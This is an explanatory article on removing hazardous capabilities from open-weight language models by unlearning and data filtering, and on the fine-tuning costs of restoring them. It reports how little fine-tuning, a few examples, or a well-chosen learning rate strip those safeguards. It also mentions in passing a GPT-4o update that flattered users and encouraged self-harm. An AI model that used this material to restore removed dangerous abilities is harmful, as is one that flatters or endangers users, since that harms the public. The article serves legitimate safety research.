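# The cost of removing capabilities from released AI models and the cost of restoring them

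## What is removed from a model, what is restored, and how are the costs counted?

Capability removal means making an AI model unable to do something dangerous, such as helping to design a pathogen, while leaving its other abilities alone. It matters most for models that a developer means to publish, because anyone who downloads a model can try to restore the missing ability. The developer spends computing power and staff time on removal, and the model sometimes loses useful abilities along with the dangerous one. Restoring the ability takes computing power, suitable training material and know-how. How much protection removal can give once a model is public depends largely on how these two sets of costs compare.

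### Weights, training and release

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that a training program adjusts a little at a time. In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the program works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Models pick up most of their knowledge in this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of data, for example to turn it into a chatbot.

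In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the main experiments on capability removal, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their longest attempt to restore the removed subject by fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as many.

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid connection. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's ability to withdraw a closed model and an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the old one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b,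 an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, the existing copies would continue to work and spread.

A developer also cannot patch those copies or watch what people do with them. Filters that screen questions and answers sit outside the weights, so a user can leave them off. Any protection that survives publication has to be in the weights, and people try to remove it there too. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Time is also short. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

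### Refusing, forgetting and never having learned

Developers can keep a model from giving dangerous help in three different ways, which are easy to confuse because the results can look the same from the outside.

Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. A cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or a little further fine-tuning can get the model to answer anyway.

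Unlearning goes further and aims to make an already trained model lose a chosen body of knowledge or a skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, judge that current unlearning methods fail against just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the knowledge was never removed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that a low test score straight after unlearning can mean the method has suppressed the knowledge but not durably removed it. O'Brien and colleagues, borrowing an image from earlier work, say that fine-tuning tends to put a thin wrapper around what a model can do, and that more fine-tuning takes the wrapper off.

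Data filtering means removing material on a subject from the training data before pretraining starts, so the model has no hidden knowledge of that material to recover. "Restoring" is a slightly misleading word here, since it means teaching the model the subject for the first time. But the model can build on what it already knows. It can read English and, if the missing subject is a part of biology, it has probably learned a good deal of the related science.

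On release day, all three kinds of model might give the same useless answer to a dangerous question, but they respond differently to further training. Even when the information is truly absent from a model, it isn't guaranteed to be hard to restore. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which the developer has excluded a dataset exactly, yet a single training step recovers what was missing. The example doesn't estimate how real models behave, but it shows that what a model contains and how fast it can change are separate quantities, so a study has to measure both.

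### What should go, what should stay, and how to test it

Researchers call the subject a model should lose the forget domain, and everything it should keep the retain domain. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked with models that read protein sequences instead of prose. Their forget domain, viral proteins, was easy to define because biological databases already label them. Forget domains are harder to define in ordinary text. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine and keep biology, so they had to decide what to do with borderline subjects. They removed virology and human physiology but kept public health and psychiatry. They then tracked biology separately, since a filter that removes too much will damage closely related knowledge first.

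Instead of testing for weapons-related ability directly, researchers use either a harmless subject, such as medicine, or a proxy benchmark, which tests related but less dangerous knowledge. They do this because a published test of weapons-related ability would reveal some of the dangerous information, and because the models they can afford to pretrain from scratch, often several times over, are mostly too weak to show any dangerous ability.

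The best-known proxy is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and the writers removed sensitive and export-controlled material. An early version had 4,157 questions. Later work uses 3,668, which the unlearning study *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To check the retain domain, researchers usually add MMLU, a general exam of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

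Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because building a weapon also takes the ability to put the pieces together in order.

WMDP scores should be read with care. Blind guessing should get 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part. They therefore cut that part to 868 questions by removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. WMDP also comes with a "forget corpus", the texts a developer is supposed to make the model unlearn. *SHRED* (2026), another unlearning study, checked the correct answers for keywords and found that only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers shared any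 with that corpus, compared with 92.9% for biology, and that many of the matches were coincidences. A model could lose everything in the corpus and still answer many of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so a poor unlearning result there may reflect the benchmark more than the method.

Many studies measure loss, which is how badly the model predicts text from the domain, instead of using exam questions. The cost experiments rely heavily on loss because it works on small models and can be used to detect small changes. But predicting text is very different from anything a criminal would attempt, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet exists to convert their measurements into a level of biological risk.

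### Counting the two bills

Removal cost is what the developer spends to take a capability out, including any loss of useful ability. Recovery cost is what someone holding the weights must spend to bring the capability back to a stated level. Compute is the part of each that researchers can count most easily, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or exaFLOP (10^18 of them), and one rule of thumb covers nearly all of it:

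training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the six comes from. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the rule gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The actual figure was 3.1 × 10^22, mostly because the team saved memory by doing some of the forward calculation twice. The rule closely matches an example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

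The rule also gives the compute for fine-tuning, as long as the fine-tuning updates all the weights. The number of parameters is then the same for fine-tuning and pretraining and cancels out, so the recovery compute as a share of pretraining compute is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

How much fine-tuning it takes to restore a capability depends heavily on how researchers define recovery. Usually, the model must match a twin trained in the same way but without the removal. Maiwald and colleagues declare recovery at the first check where the fine-tuned model equals or beats its unfiltered twin. They checked only every few hundred steps, so they report a range. Rathi and Radford fine-tune until the model's loss on medical text matches that of the unfiltered baseline. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the same standard and count the fine-tuning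 tokens needed to meet it.

The compute needed to reach parity depends on the test. For the largest protein model, matching the twin at predicting viral sequences took between two and five times as much compute as matching it at predicting the effects of mutations, with the same weights and fine-tuning data. Matching the unfiltered twin also doesn't require much ability if the twin was never good at the subject, and someone who needs only part of the ability can stop fine-tuning early and use less compute.

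Costs can be counted in steps, tokens, FLOPs or dollars. A step is one update of the weights, but studies differ in how much text each step covers. A fine-tuning step in the protein experiments covered eight times as many tokens as one in *Deep Ignorance*, so resistance to "10,000 steps" means little without the number of tokens per step. Token counts avoid this problem but ignore model size, and a bigger model needs more compute to process each token. FLOPs account for model size. Converting them to dollars requires further assumptions about how efficiently the chips run and what they cost to rent. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34% of the peak speed of an H100, a standard AI chip, at $4 an hour, which works out at about $3.30 per exaFLOP. That price will change over time, even though the FLOP count for a given run stays the same.

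None of these units includes the cost of finding the data, which can change how methods rank. Suppose that undoing method A takes 50 million tokens of specialist papers that an expert has to find and vet, while undoing method B takes 500 million tokens of public web text. B looks ten times more resistant in tokens and FLOPs, but A could easily be more resistant in dollars, because the expert costs far more than the chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble, but they say nobody has worked out how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do. Maiwald and colleagues don't count the cost of data, which is reasonable because most protein sequences are public.

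Skill is different again, because people need it mainly to start fine-tuning and need little more to continue. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise for thousands more. Making a safeguard last ten times as many steps may therefore deter far fewer people than you would expect from a tenfold increase.

### Why a large slowdown does not mean a large recovery cost

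An effective-compute slowdown measures how much filtering the training data weakens a model in the forget domain. Researchers train a model on filtered data and measure its loss in that domain. They then use a curve fitted to unfiltered models to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and divide the filtered model's compute by that amount. Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000 for their largest model under their strictest filter (their appendix gives the inverse ratio). This means an unfiltered model could match that model's medical ability with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

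An invented example shows why this does not mean that restoring the medical capability would cost 7,000 times as much as the original training.

Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 1,000,000 units of compute, and it is only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1,000 units. The slowdown is 1,000. If medicine normally makes up 1% of the training text, an unfiltered model of full size would have used 10,000 of its million units on medicine. Training the filtered model once on all the missing medical text would therefore take 10,000 units. Since the model already handles language and general science, perhaps a tenth of that text would be enough, which would take 1,000 units. Multiplying the original training compute by the slowdown would give a billion units, which overestimates the compute needed to restore the subject by a factor of a million.

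One problem is that the slowdown describes ordinary training on a general mixture of text, while recovery means training on exactly the missing subject. Another is that loss falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly as compute raised to a small negative power. If that power were −0.05 (again an invented figure), a thousandfold cut in compute would raise the loss by only about 40%. A modest gap in ability therefore corresponds to a very large ratio of compute.

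Slowdown is a good measure of how thoroughly a filter worked, but a poor guide to how many tokens it will take to undo the filter. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing individual medical tokens gave a slowdown of 7,000 and removing whole documents gave about 30, a difference of more than a factor of 200. Yet their fine-tuning results suggest that the token-filtered model needed only about nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered one to return to parity.

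### Three meanings of "asymmetry"

People who write about open-weight safety often say that the costs favour the attacker. This can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that capabilities removed at low cost can also be restored at low cost. Refusal training and unlearning cost little compared with pretraining, and Maiwald and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning reverse them at negligible cost. The costs are hardly asymmetric, since both sides spend very little, but the developer's spending has little lasting effect. The claim covers only the methods tried so far, and a better method could overturn it.

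A stronger claim is that lasting removal costs about as much as pretraining, while restoration costs a small fraction of that. Filtering itself added less than 1% to the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but it has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who has already finished a model must pay for the whole run again. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may only discover that a filter was badly designed at the end of a long run, and would then also have to repeat it. Someone restoring the capability starts from the finished model and gets everything else the developer paid for, including its grammar and general science, for free. For the largest of the protein models, the chip time for restoration cost less than $80. But a small fraction of a very large pretraining budget can still be a lot of money, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether anyone can afford restoration.

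Even if recovery were expensive, a developer who publishes weights would have to hold out against everyone, indefinitely, with a safeguard that can never be updated. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. Chips get cheaper, techniques improve, and only one person has to succeed and share the result. If restoring a capability costs $50,000 and 5,000 people download the restored copy, the first person probably pays the full amount and the rest pay nothing, though the average is $10 each. A high recovery cost still helps because fewer people can afford to go first. How much it helps depends on whether any of them would want to give the result away, which fine-tuning experiments don't measure.

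## How cheap is it to remove a capability after training, and how cheap to bring it back?

Unlearning lets a developer remove a capability without pretraining the model again. On the small models that researchers usually test, an unlearning run takes minutes or hours on a single chip, and undoing it often takes no longer.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses ordinary training: the program takes text from the forget domain and nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. The loss has no upper limit, and a program that only pushes it up will eventually wreck the model. Developers therefore usually add a term that trains the model normally on text from the retain domain. This combination, called gradient difference, minimizes

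total loss = −(loss on forget text) + α × (loss on retain text)

where α sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping everything else. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler variant. It compares the model with the original and eases off once the model has become much less likely than the original to produce the forget text.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, works inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and hands it to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and draws a random direction, which stays the same for the whole run. The program then feeds in text from the forget domain and adjusts the weights so that the layer's output moves towards a point far out in that direction. It also feeds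 in ordinary text and adjusts the weights to keep the output where it was in the original model. If h is the layer's current output, h₀ its output in the original model, u the random direction and c a scaling factor, RMU minimizes

total loss = ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

After enough steps, a question about virology produces noise at that layer, so the later layers receive nothing useful and the model writes gibberish. A question about history passes through almost unchanged. RMU uses a random direction, while CUT, an early version of the method, used one intended to be meaningful. Li and colleagues computed it by subtracting the model's representation of "You are an expert at" a subject from its representation of "You are a novice at" the same subject.

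Circuit breaking also changes internal representations, but it pushes them away from the original ones rather than toward a random target. It trains the model until its representation of dangerous text is at right angles to the original, while a second term in the training objective holds representations of harmless text in place. The name refers to interrupting a harmful answer partway through. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with data filtering. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method, MLP Breaking, which applies the right-angle rule to the parts of each layer where models seem to store many of their facts.

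### What removal costs

The computing needed to remove a capability costs little. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested unlearning on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one A100, a common data-centre chip. An RMU run took about 20 minutes, and a run of LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a term that protects other abilities, took about an hour. Doshi and Stickland needed roughly ten runs to find good settings for each combination of model, method and dataset, partly because results varied a lot between checkpoints even with the same settings. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for the newer H100, ten runs would cost about $13 for RMU and $40 for LLMU, excluding testing.

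The loss of other abilities is a bigger drawback. When Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to remove the WMDP biology material from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, its MMLU score fell from 65% to 51% and its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 5.2 out of 10. RMU did less damage. Li and colleagues found that CUT lowered the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model by only 1.5 points and that of a 34-billion-parameter model by about 4. But MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, and the average hid large losses in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what they wanted to remove.

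*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how much each of 12 methods damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which were virology, college biology and computer security. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU removed 48% of the model's original accuracy on WMDP and 28% of its accuracy on the neighbouring subjects. Gradient ascent removed 55% and 57%, which left the model guessing on both. It also raised perplexity on general text (roughly, how many equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step) about a thousandfold. Three methods barely affected accuracy on either. Results on one model may not carry over to another, since RMU barely changed the larger Qwen3-32B.

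Counterfactual tuning is meant to replace a model's knowledge by training it on invented alternatives, such as a false birthplace for a real person. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared it with other methods on facts about 200 public figures. For each method, they divided the accuracy lost on unrelated questions by the accuracy lost on the targeted questions. For Llama 3 8B, this ratio was 0.28 for gradient ascent and 0.61 for the best counterfactual method. Basic counterfactual tuning had a ratio of 1.30, meaning that it reduced accuracy more on unrelated questions than on targeted ones.

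Counterfactual tuning also made the model more prone to falsehoods on other subjects. On a test of hallucination, the share of good answers fell from 71% to 38%, compared with 66% after gradient ascent. This is partly because the fictions contradict each other. One passage may give an author's birthplace as Beijing and the next as London, and nearly half of the pairs of invented passages pulled the weights in opposing directions. Making the fictions consistent improved the forgetting, but it required another language model to write 500 passages for each person and a program to check them all.

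Gradient ascent looks fairly harmless in Ye and colleagues' study and very damaging in Ataee and Triantafillou's. Much of the difference is probably due to how aggressively each team applied it. Ye and colleagues' model could still answer 47% of the questions it was meant to fail, while Ataee and Triantafillou's did no better than guessing. The subjects also differ, and facts about a few hundred people are easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than a branch of biology is.

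Newer methods do less collateral damage. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, first estimate how sensitive the model's answers on retain text are to every combination of weight changes. They then take a few large steps along the combinations that hurt the forget domain and hardly affect anything else:

new weights = old weights + step size × G⁻¹ × (direction that raises the forget loss fastest)

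G is the table of sensitivities, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks any change that would disturb the model's behavior on the retain text. Eight steps on a single H100 cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP biology from 64% to 30%, about the same as RMU, and lowered its MMLU score by about one point. On 30,000 everyday instructions, the model's answers shifted a little over half as much as under RMU. Both methods made the model produce gibberish on some harmless texts that mentioned viruses or hacking, and a third method, ELM, left it answering simple programming requests with non sequiturs.

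### What comes back, and what that proves

Li and colleagues tested CUT in two ways that did not change the model's weights. A simple classifier using the model's internal representations picked out the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the model treated with CUT still produced gibberish. However, they reported in 2024 that CUT does not stop people from restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning an open model.

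If fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forbidden material restores its score, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They use a strict definition of erasure. For example, a method has erased the founding year of the World Health Organization only if the weights would look the same whether the correct year was 1948 or 1949, so that nobody could work it out from them.

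The test needs facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For each dataset, Deeb and Roger split 785 facts into five equal groups. They applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups contain no clues to the fifth, a model that gets the fifth right must have kept the answers despite the unlearning.

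They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tuned each method so that the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on the retain domain. The facts came from 20th-century history, MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They then calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the unseen facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

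The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean closing about four-fifths of the gap between guessing and the original score. Harsher unlearning didn't help much. Even when Deeb and Roger ran RMU so hard that accuracy on the retain domain fell to 25%, the historical dates came back.

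The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning before they tried to remove them. Recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, close to what guessing would give, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about unlearning benchmarks in which a model is also taught invented facts that researchers then try to remove. On one of these, TOFU, McKinney and colleagues' method nearly matched a model that had never seen the facts. The method did much worse when they fine-tuned a model from which they had tried to remove WMDP knowledge.

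The Deeb and Roger test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the others. It also can't prove erasure, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts would then do little to uncover the rest.

### Harmless training undoes it too

Fine-tuning on general text can restore the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Llama 3's score rose from 11% after RMU to 72% on WMDP biology, and from 6% to 47% on cybersecurity, about the same as the original model's scores. The run took 20 minutes, as long as RMU had, and in their tests on a broader set of biology facts a tenth of the steps was usually enough. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports earlier work in which ten unrelated examples restored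 most of what RMU had removed, and another technique fully restored WMDP biology accuracy without changing any weights.

Restoring the capability may cost less than removing it did. At the same chip price, the fine-tuning run costs about $1.30 and the data is free, while the developer's ten attempts cost $13. A company that downloads an unlearned model and adapts it for customer service may also bring back the dangerous knowledge accidentally, without noticing.

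Llama 3 is very unlikely to have learned hundreds of specialist answers in 20 minutes from web pages on general subjects, so the recovery is strong evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland describe the result as a filter that stops the model from answering.

Their other evidence for a filter is more mixed. After LLMU, Llama 3 scored only 3% on WMDP biology, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it mostly failed to give an answer. When it did answer, it was right 59% of the time. The equivalent figure for RMU was 30%, not much better than guessing, so the case for suppression there rests mainly on the fine-tuning results. Doshi and Stickland also report that rewording or translating the questions raised accuracy by as much as 1,750%, but this was a rise from 1% to 18% on cybersecurity questions, which is still below guessing and well short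 of the original 47%.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why so little training is enough. They looked at how a model's internal representations vary from one piece of forget text to another, and found that a few directions account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changes the representations along those directions. Because many different texts share them, training on some of the texts repairs the damage for the others as well, often by more than 90%. Using a simplified, linear model of training, they estimate that

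share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−k × variance × steps)

where the variance is that of the forget text along a given direction and k is a constant. Suppose a direction with high variance has recovered by 95%. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would by then have recovered by only 3%, and would need a hundred times as many steps to catch up. Existing methods do most of their work exactly where it is easiest to undo.

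This doesn't settle what happens to every piece of knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a change inside a model could reflect removal, suppression or a new route to the same knowledge, and they can't tell which from their measurements. If suppression is the main problem, training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one might help, because the hidden knowledge may not transfer, but this takes far more compute.

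### What newer tests found

The 2024 findings still hold for most methods. McKinney and colleagues took models unlearned with RMU, ELM and their own method and fine-tuned them for 200 steps, which restored nearly all the WMDP biology accuracy. Their method held up best when the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia, but it failed when the text came from biology papers, including harmless ones. They don't claim that it resists fine-tuning, and they say it can't protect a model whose weights are public. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods prevented relearning on the same benchmark once the researchers had tried enough learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). A method can therefore look resistant only because its testers picked a poor learning rate.

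A method can also appear to resist relearning because it has broken the model. In Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning test, the model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on WMDP, roughly everything it had lost. Models treated with gradient ascent and other destructive methods regained at most about one point. Judged only by recovery, gradient ascent would rank far above RMU, even though it leaves the model useless.

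Some recent methods do better without ruining the model. Xiao and colleagues repeated the Deeb and Roger test on Llama 3.1 8B with two more methods. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), a 2025 technique, removes the most widely shared directions from each weight update. Their own method, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), also leaves those directions out of the loss, so unlearning has to act on the ones that recover slowly. The table gives their results for biology, in percent.

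| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After retraining on other facts | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With both additions, the model still scored close to chance after retraining and lost almost none of its general ability. Its accuracy on cybersecurity rose from 26% to 32%, while that of the model treated with RMU rose from 29% to 55%. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar result for a different technique. After three passes over the relearning data, accuracy on WMDP biology was still 26%, while accuracy with NPO had risen from 26% to 51%. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy with NPO reached 63%.

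The claim that every unlearning method fails the Deeb and Roger test is therefore out of date. It is less clear how much harder the newer methods make recovery, because both results come from fairly short fine-tuning runs and someone with the weights can keep going. Xiao and colleagues' formula predicts slower recovery along the less shared directions, though they argue that it would never be complete because the training signals along those directions tend to cancel out. Earlier methods also looked strong until people who hadn't designed them tried other kinds of fine-tuning.

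### What it is good for when the weights stay private

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers decides who can fine-tune the model and what happens afterwards. Li and colleagues envisaged a customer fine-tuning a model through a paid API, with the company applying unlearning before anyone can use the result. This gives the company another chance to suppress any dangerous knowledge that the fine-tuning brought back.

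McKinney and colleagues found a way to do this without running the unlearning again. The company saves the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, and adds it to whatever the customer's fine-tuning produces:

weights to serve = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This is a single addition, so it takes almost no compute. It lowered WMDP biology accuracy again even in models that the team had fine-tuned directly on the material to be forgotten, and it worked better with the team's own method than with RMU or ELM. The suppression wasn't complete, but the company can test each model before serving it and run the unlearning again if the result isn't good enough.

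Users who can only send prompts recover much less of an unlearned model's removed capability than people who can fine-tune it. The best of Doshi and Stickland's rewordings and translations raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model treated with RMU from 15% to 29% on WMDP biology, while the original model scored 66%. Deeb and Roger point out that people have jailbroken RMU models with carefully written prompts, so a company would still want filters and monitoring around the model. If the weights leak, whoever has them can fine-tune the model as cheaply as if the company had published it.

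## Does leaving the material out of training make a capability costly to restore?

Restoring a capability takes more fine-tuning if the developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data than if the developer removed the capability afterwards. Estimates range from 1.5 times as much to more than ten times as much, depending on the filter and the method researchers compare it with. But even the longest recovery attempts in *Deep Ignorance*, the larger of the two main studies of filtering in language models, took less than a day on two chips.

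### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of English web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and the rest was mostly academic writing and instruction-following examples. The team included more science in this stage than is usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for filtering to make a difference.

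The first of the filter's two stages searches for keywords. The team had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out specialist terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP forget corpus. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

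The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to judge whether a text is about the forbidden subject. A notice asking people to cover their coughs might contain flagged words, but the classifier should let it through. The team set the classifier to reject any document it gave more than about a 1% chance of being relevant.

More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. It added proportionally more chip time. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The chips were probably idle for much of the filtering run while ordinary processors searched for keywords. A developer has to filter the data only once and can then train any number of models on it.

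O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter removes everything that the keyword stage flags. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but on the annealing text it uses both stages and replaces what it removes with flagged documents that the classifier approved. The table shows their results in percent. Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test, and the last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

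| Model | Documents removed (web pages / annealing text) | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 / 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 8.4 / 9.4 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 8.4 / 5.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology.

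The team also tested whether the filtered model did badly because it had seen too few exam questions. They trained the weakly filtered and unfiltered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on WMDP biology, and the gap stayed at about ten points.

The filters did little harm to general ability. The weakly filtered model beat the unfiltered one on average, mostly because of a seven-point gain on one reading test. There is no obvious reason why removing biology material should improve reading, so differences of a few points could be chance.

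None of these models was strong. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the full WMDP biology test right. On the multiple-choice version in the table, the unfiltered model scores 43%, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B scores 65%. A filtered model therefore has to gain only 8 to 12 points to match the unfiltered one, and would still know much less than an ordinary open-weight model of its size.

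### What 305 million tokens of fine-tuning did

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which an earlier study had found to be the hardest post-training method to undo. They also tested a version that added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal representations during training to make the safeguard withstand such changes. Before any tampering, both versions protected about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

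After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, as Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models did after training on general web pages. The filtered models' scores didn't change. This is good evidence that filtering leaves little hidden knowledge for unrelated training to uncover, so a company adapting a filtered model is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

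In the harder test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology papers in the WMDP forget corpus for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest run in the ten earlier studies they list was 3,000 steps. The test also favoured recovery because the exam questions came from the same body of papers. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level early in the run. The filtered models also improved, but in their summary the researchers describe them as still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model.

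The figure of 305 million tokens is therefore where the team stopped, and full recovery under their conditions would take an unknown number more. Maiwald and colleagues, however, later wrote that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens, and put the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. On the original evidence, that money would buy only a partial recovery.

The filtered model's scores rose with further training, but some public descriptions overstate its resistance. In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team is more careful in its own summary. It claims that filtering resists tampering, but does not expect it to withstand an unlimited amount of good data, and hopes the resistance will be enough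 against people who have little data.

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering has more than a tenfold advantage over post-training methods, but they compared it with two forms of circuit breaking, not with the newer unlearning methods that Xiao and colleagues tested. The result may also depend on details of the models unrelated to the information they contain. An October 2026 re-test, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's measured advantage could vanish or reverse after an easy change that leaves the model's behaviour untouched. A developer who uses the same filter therefore can't assume they will get the same advantage.

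The team also tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false facts and adding the results to the annealing text. Fine-tuning then restored multiple-choice scores slightly more slowly, but on most other tests the false papers helped the models more often than they hurt them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn enough from text that merely sounds like biology to guess better. Adding circuit breaking worked better, protecting filtered models against prompts containing worked examples, though it may have helped only slightly against fine-tuning.

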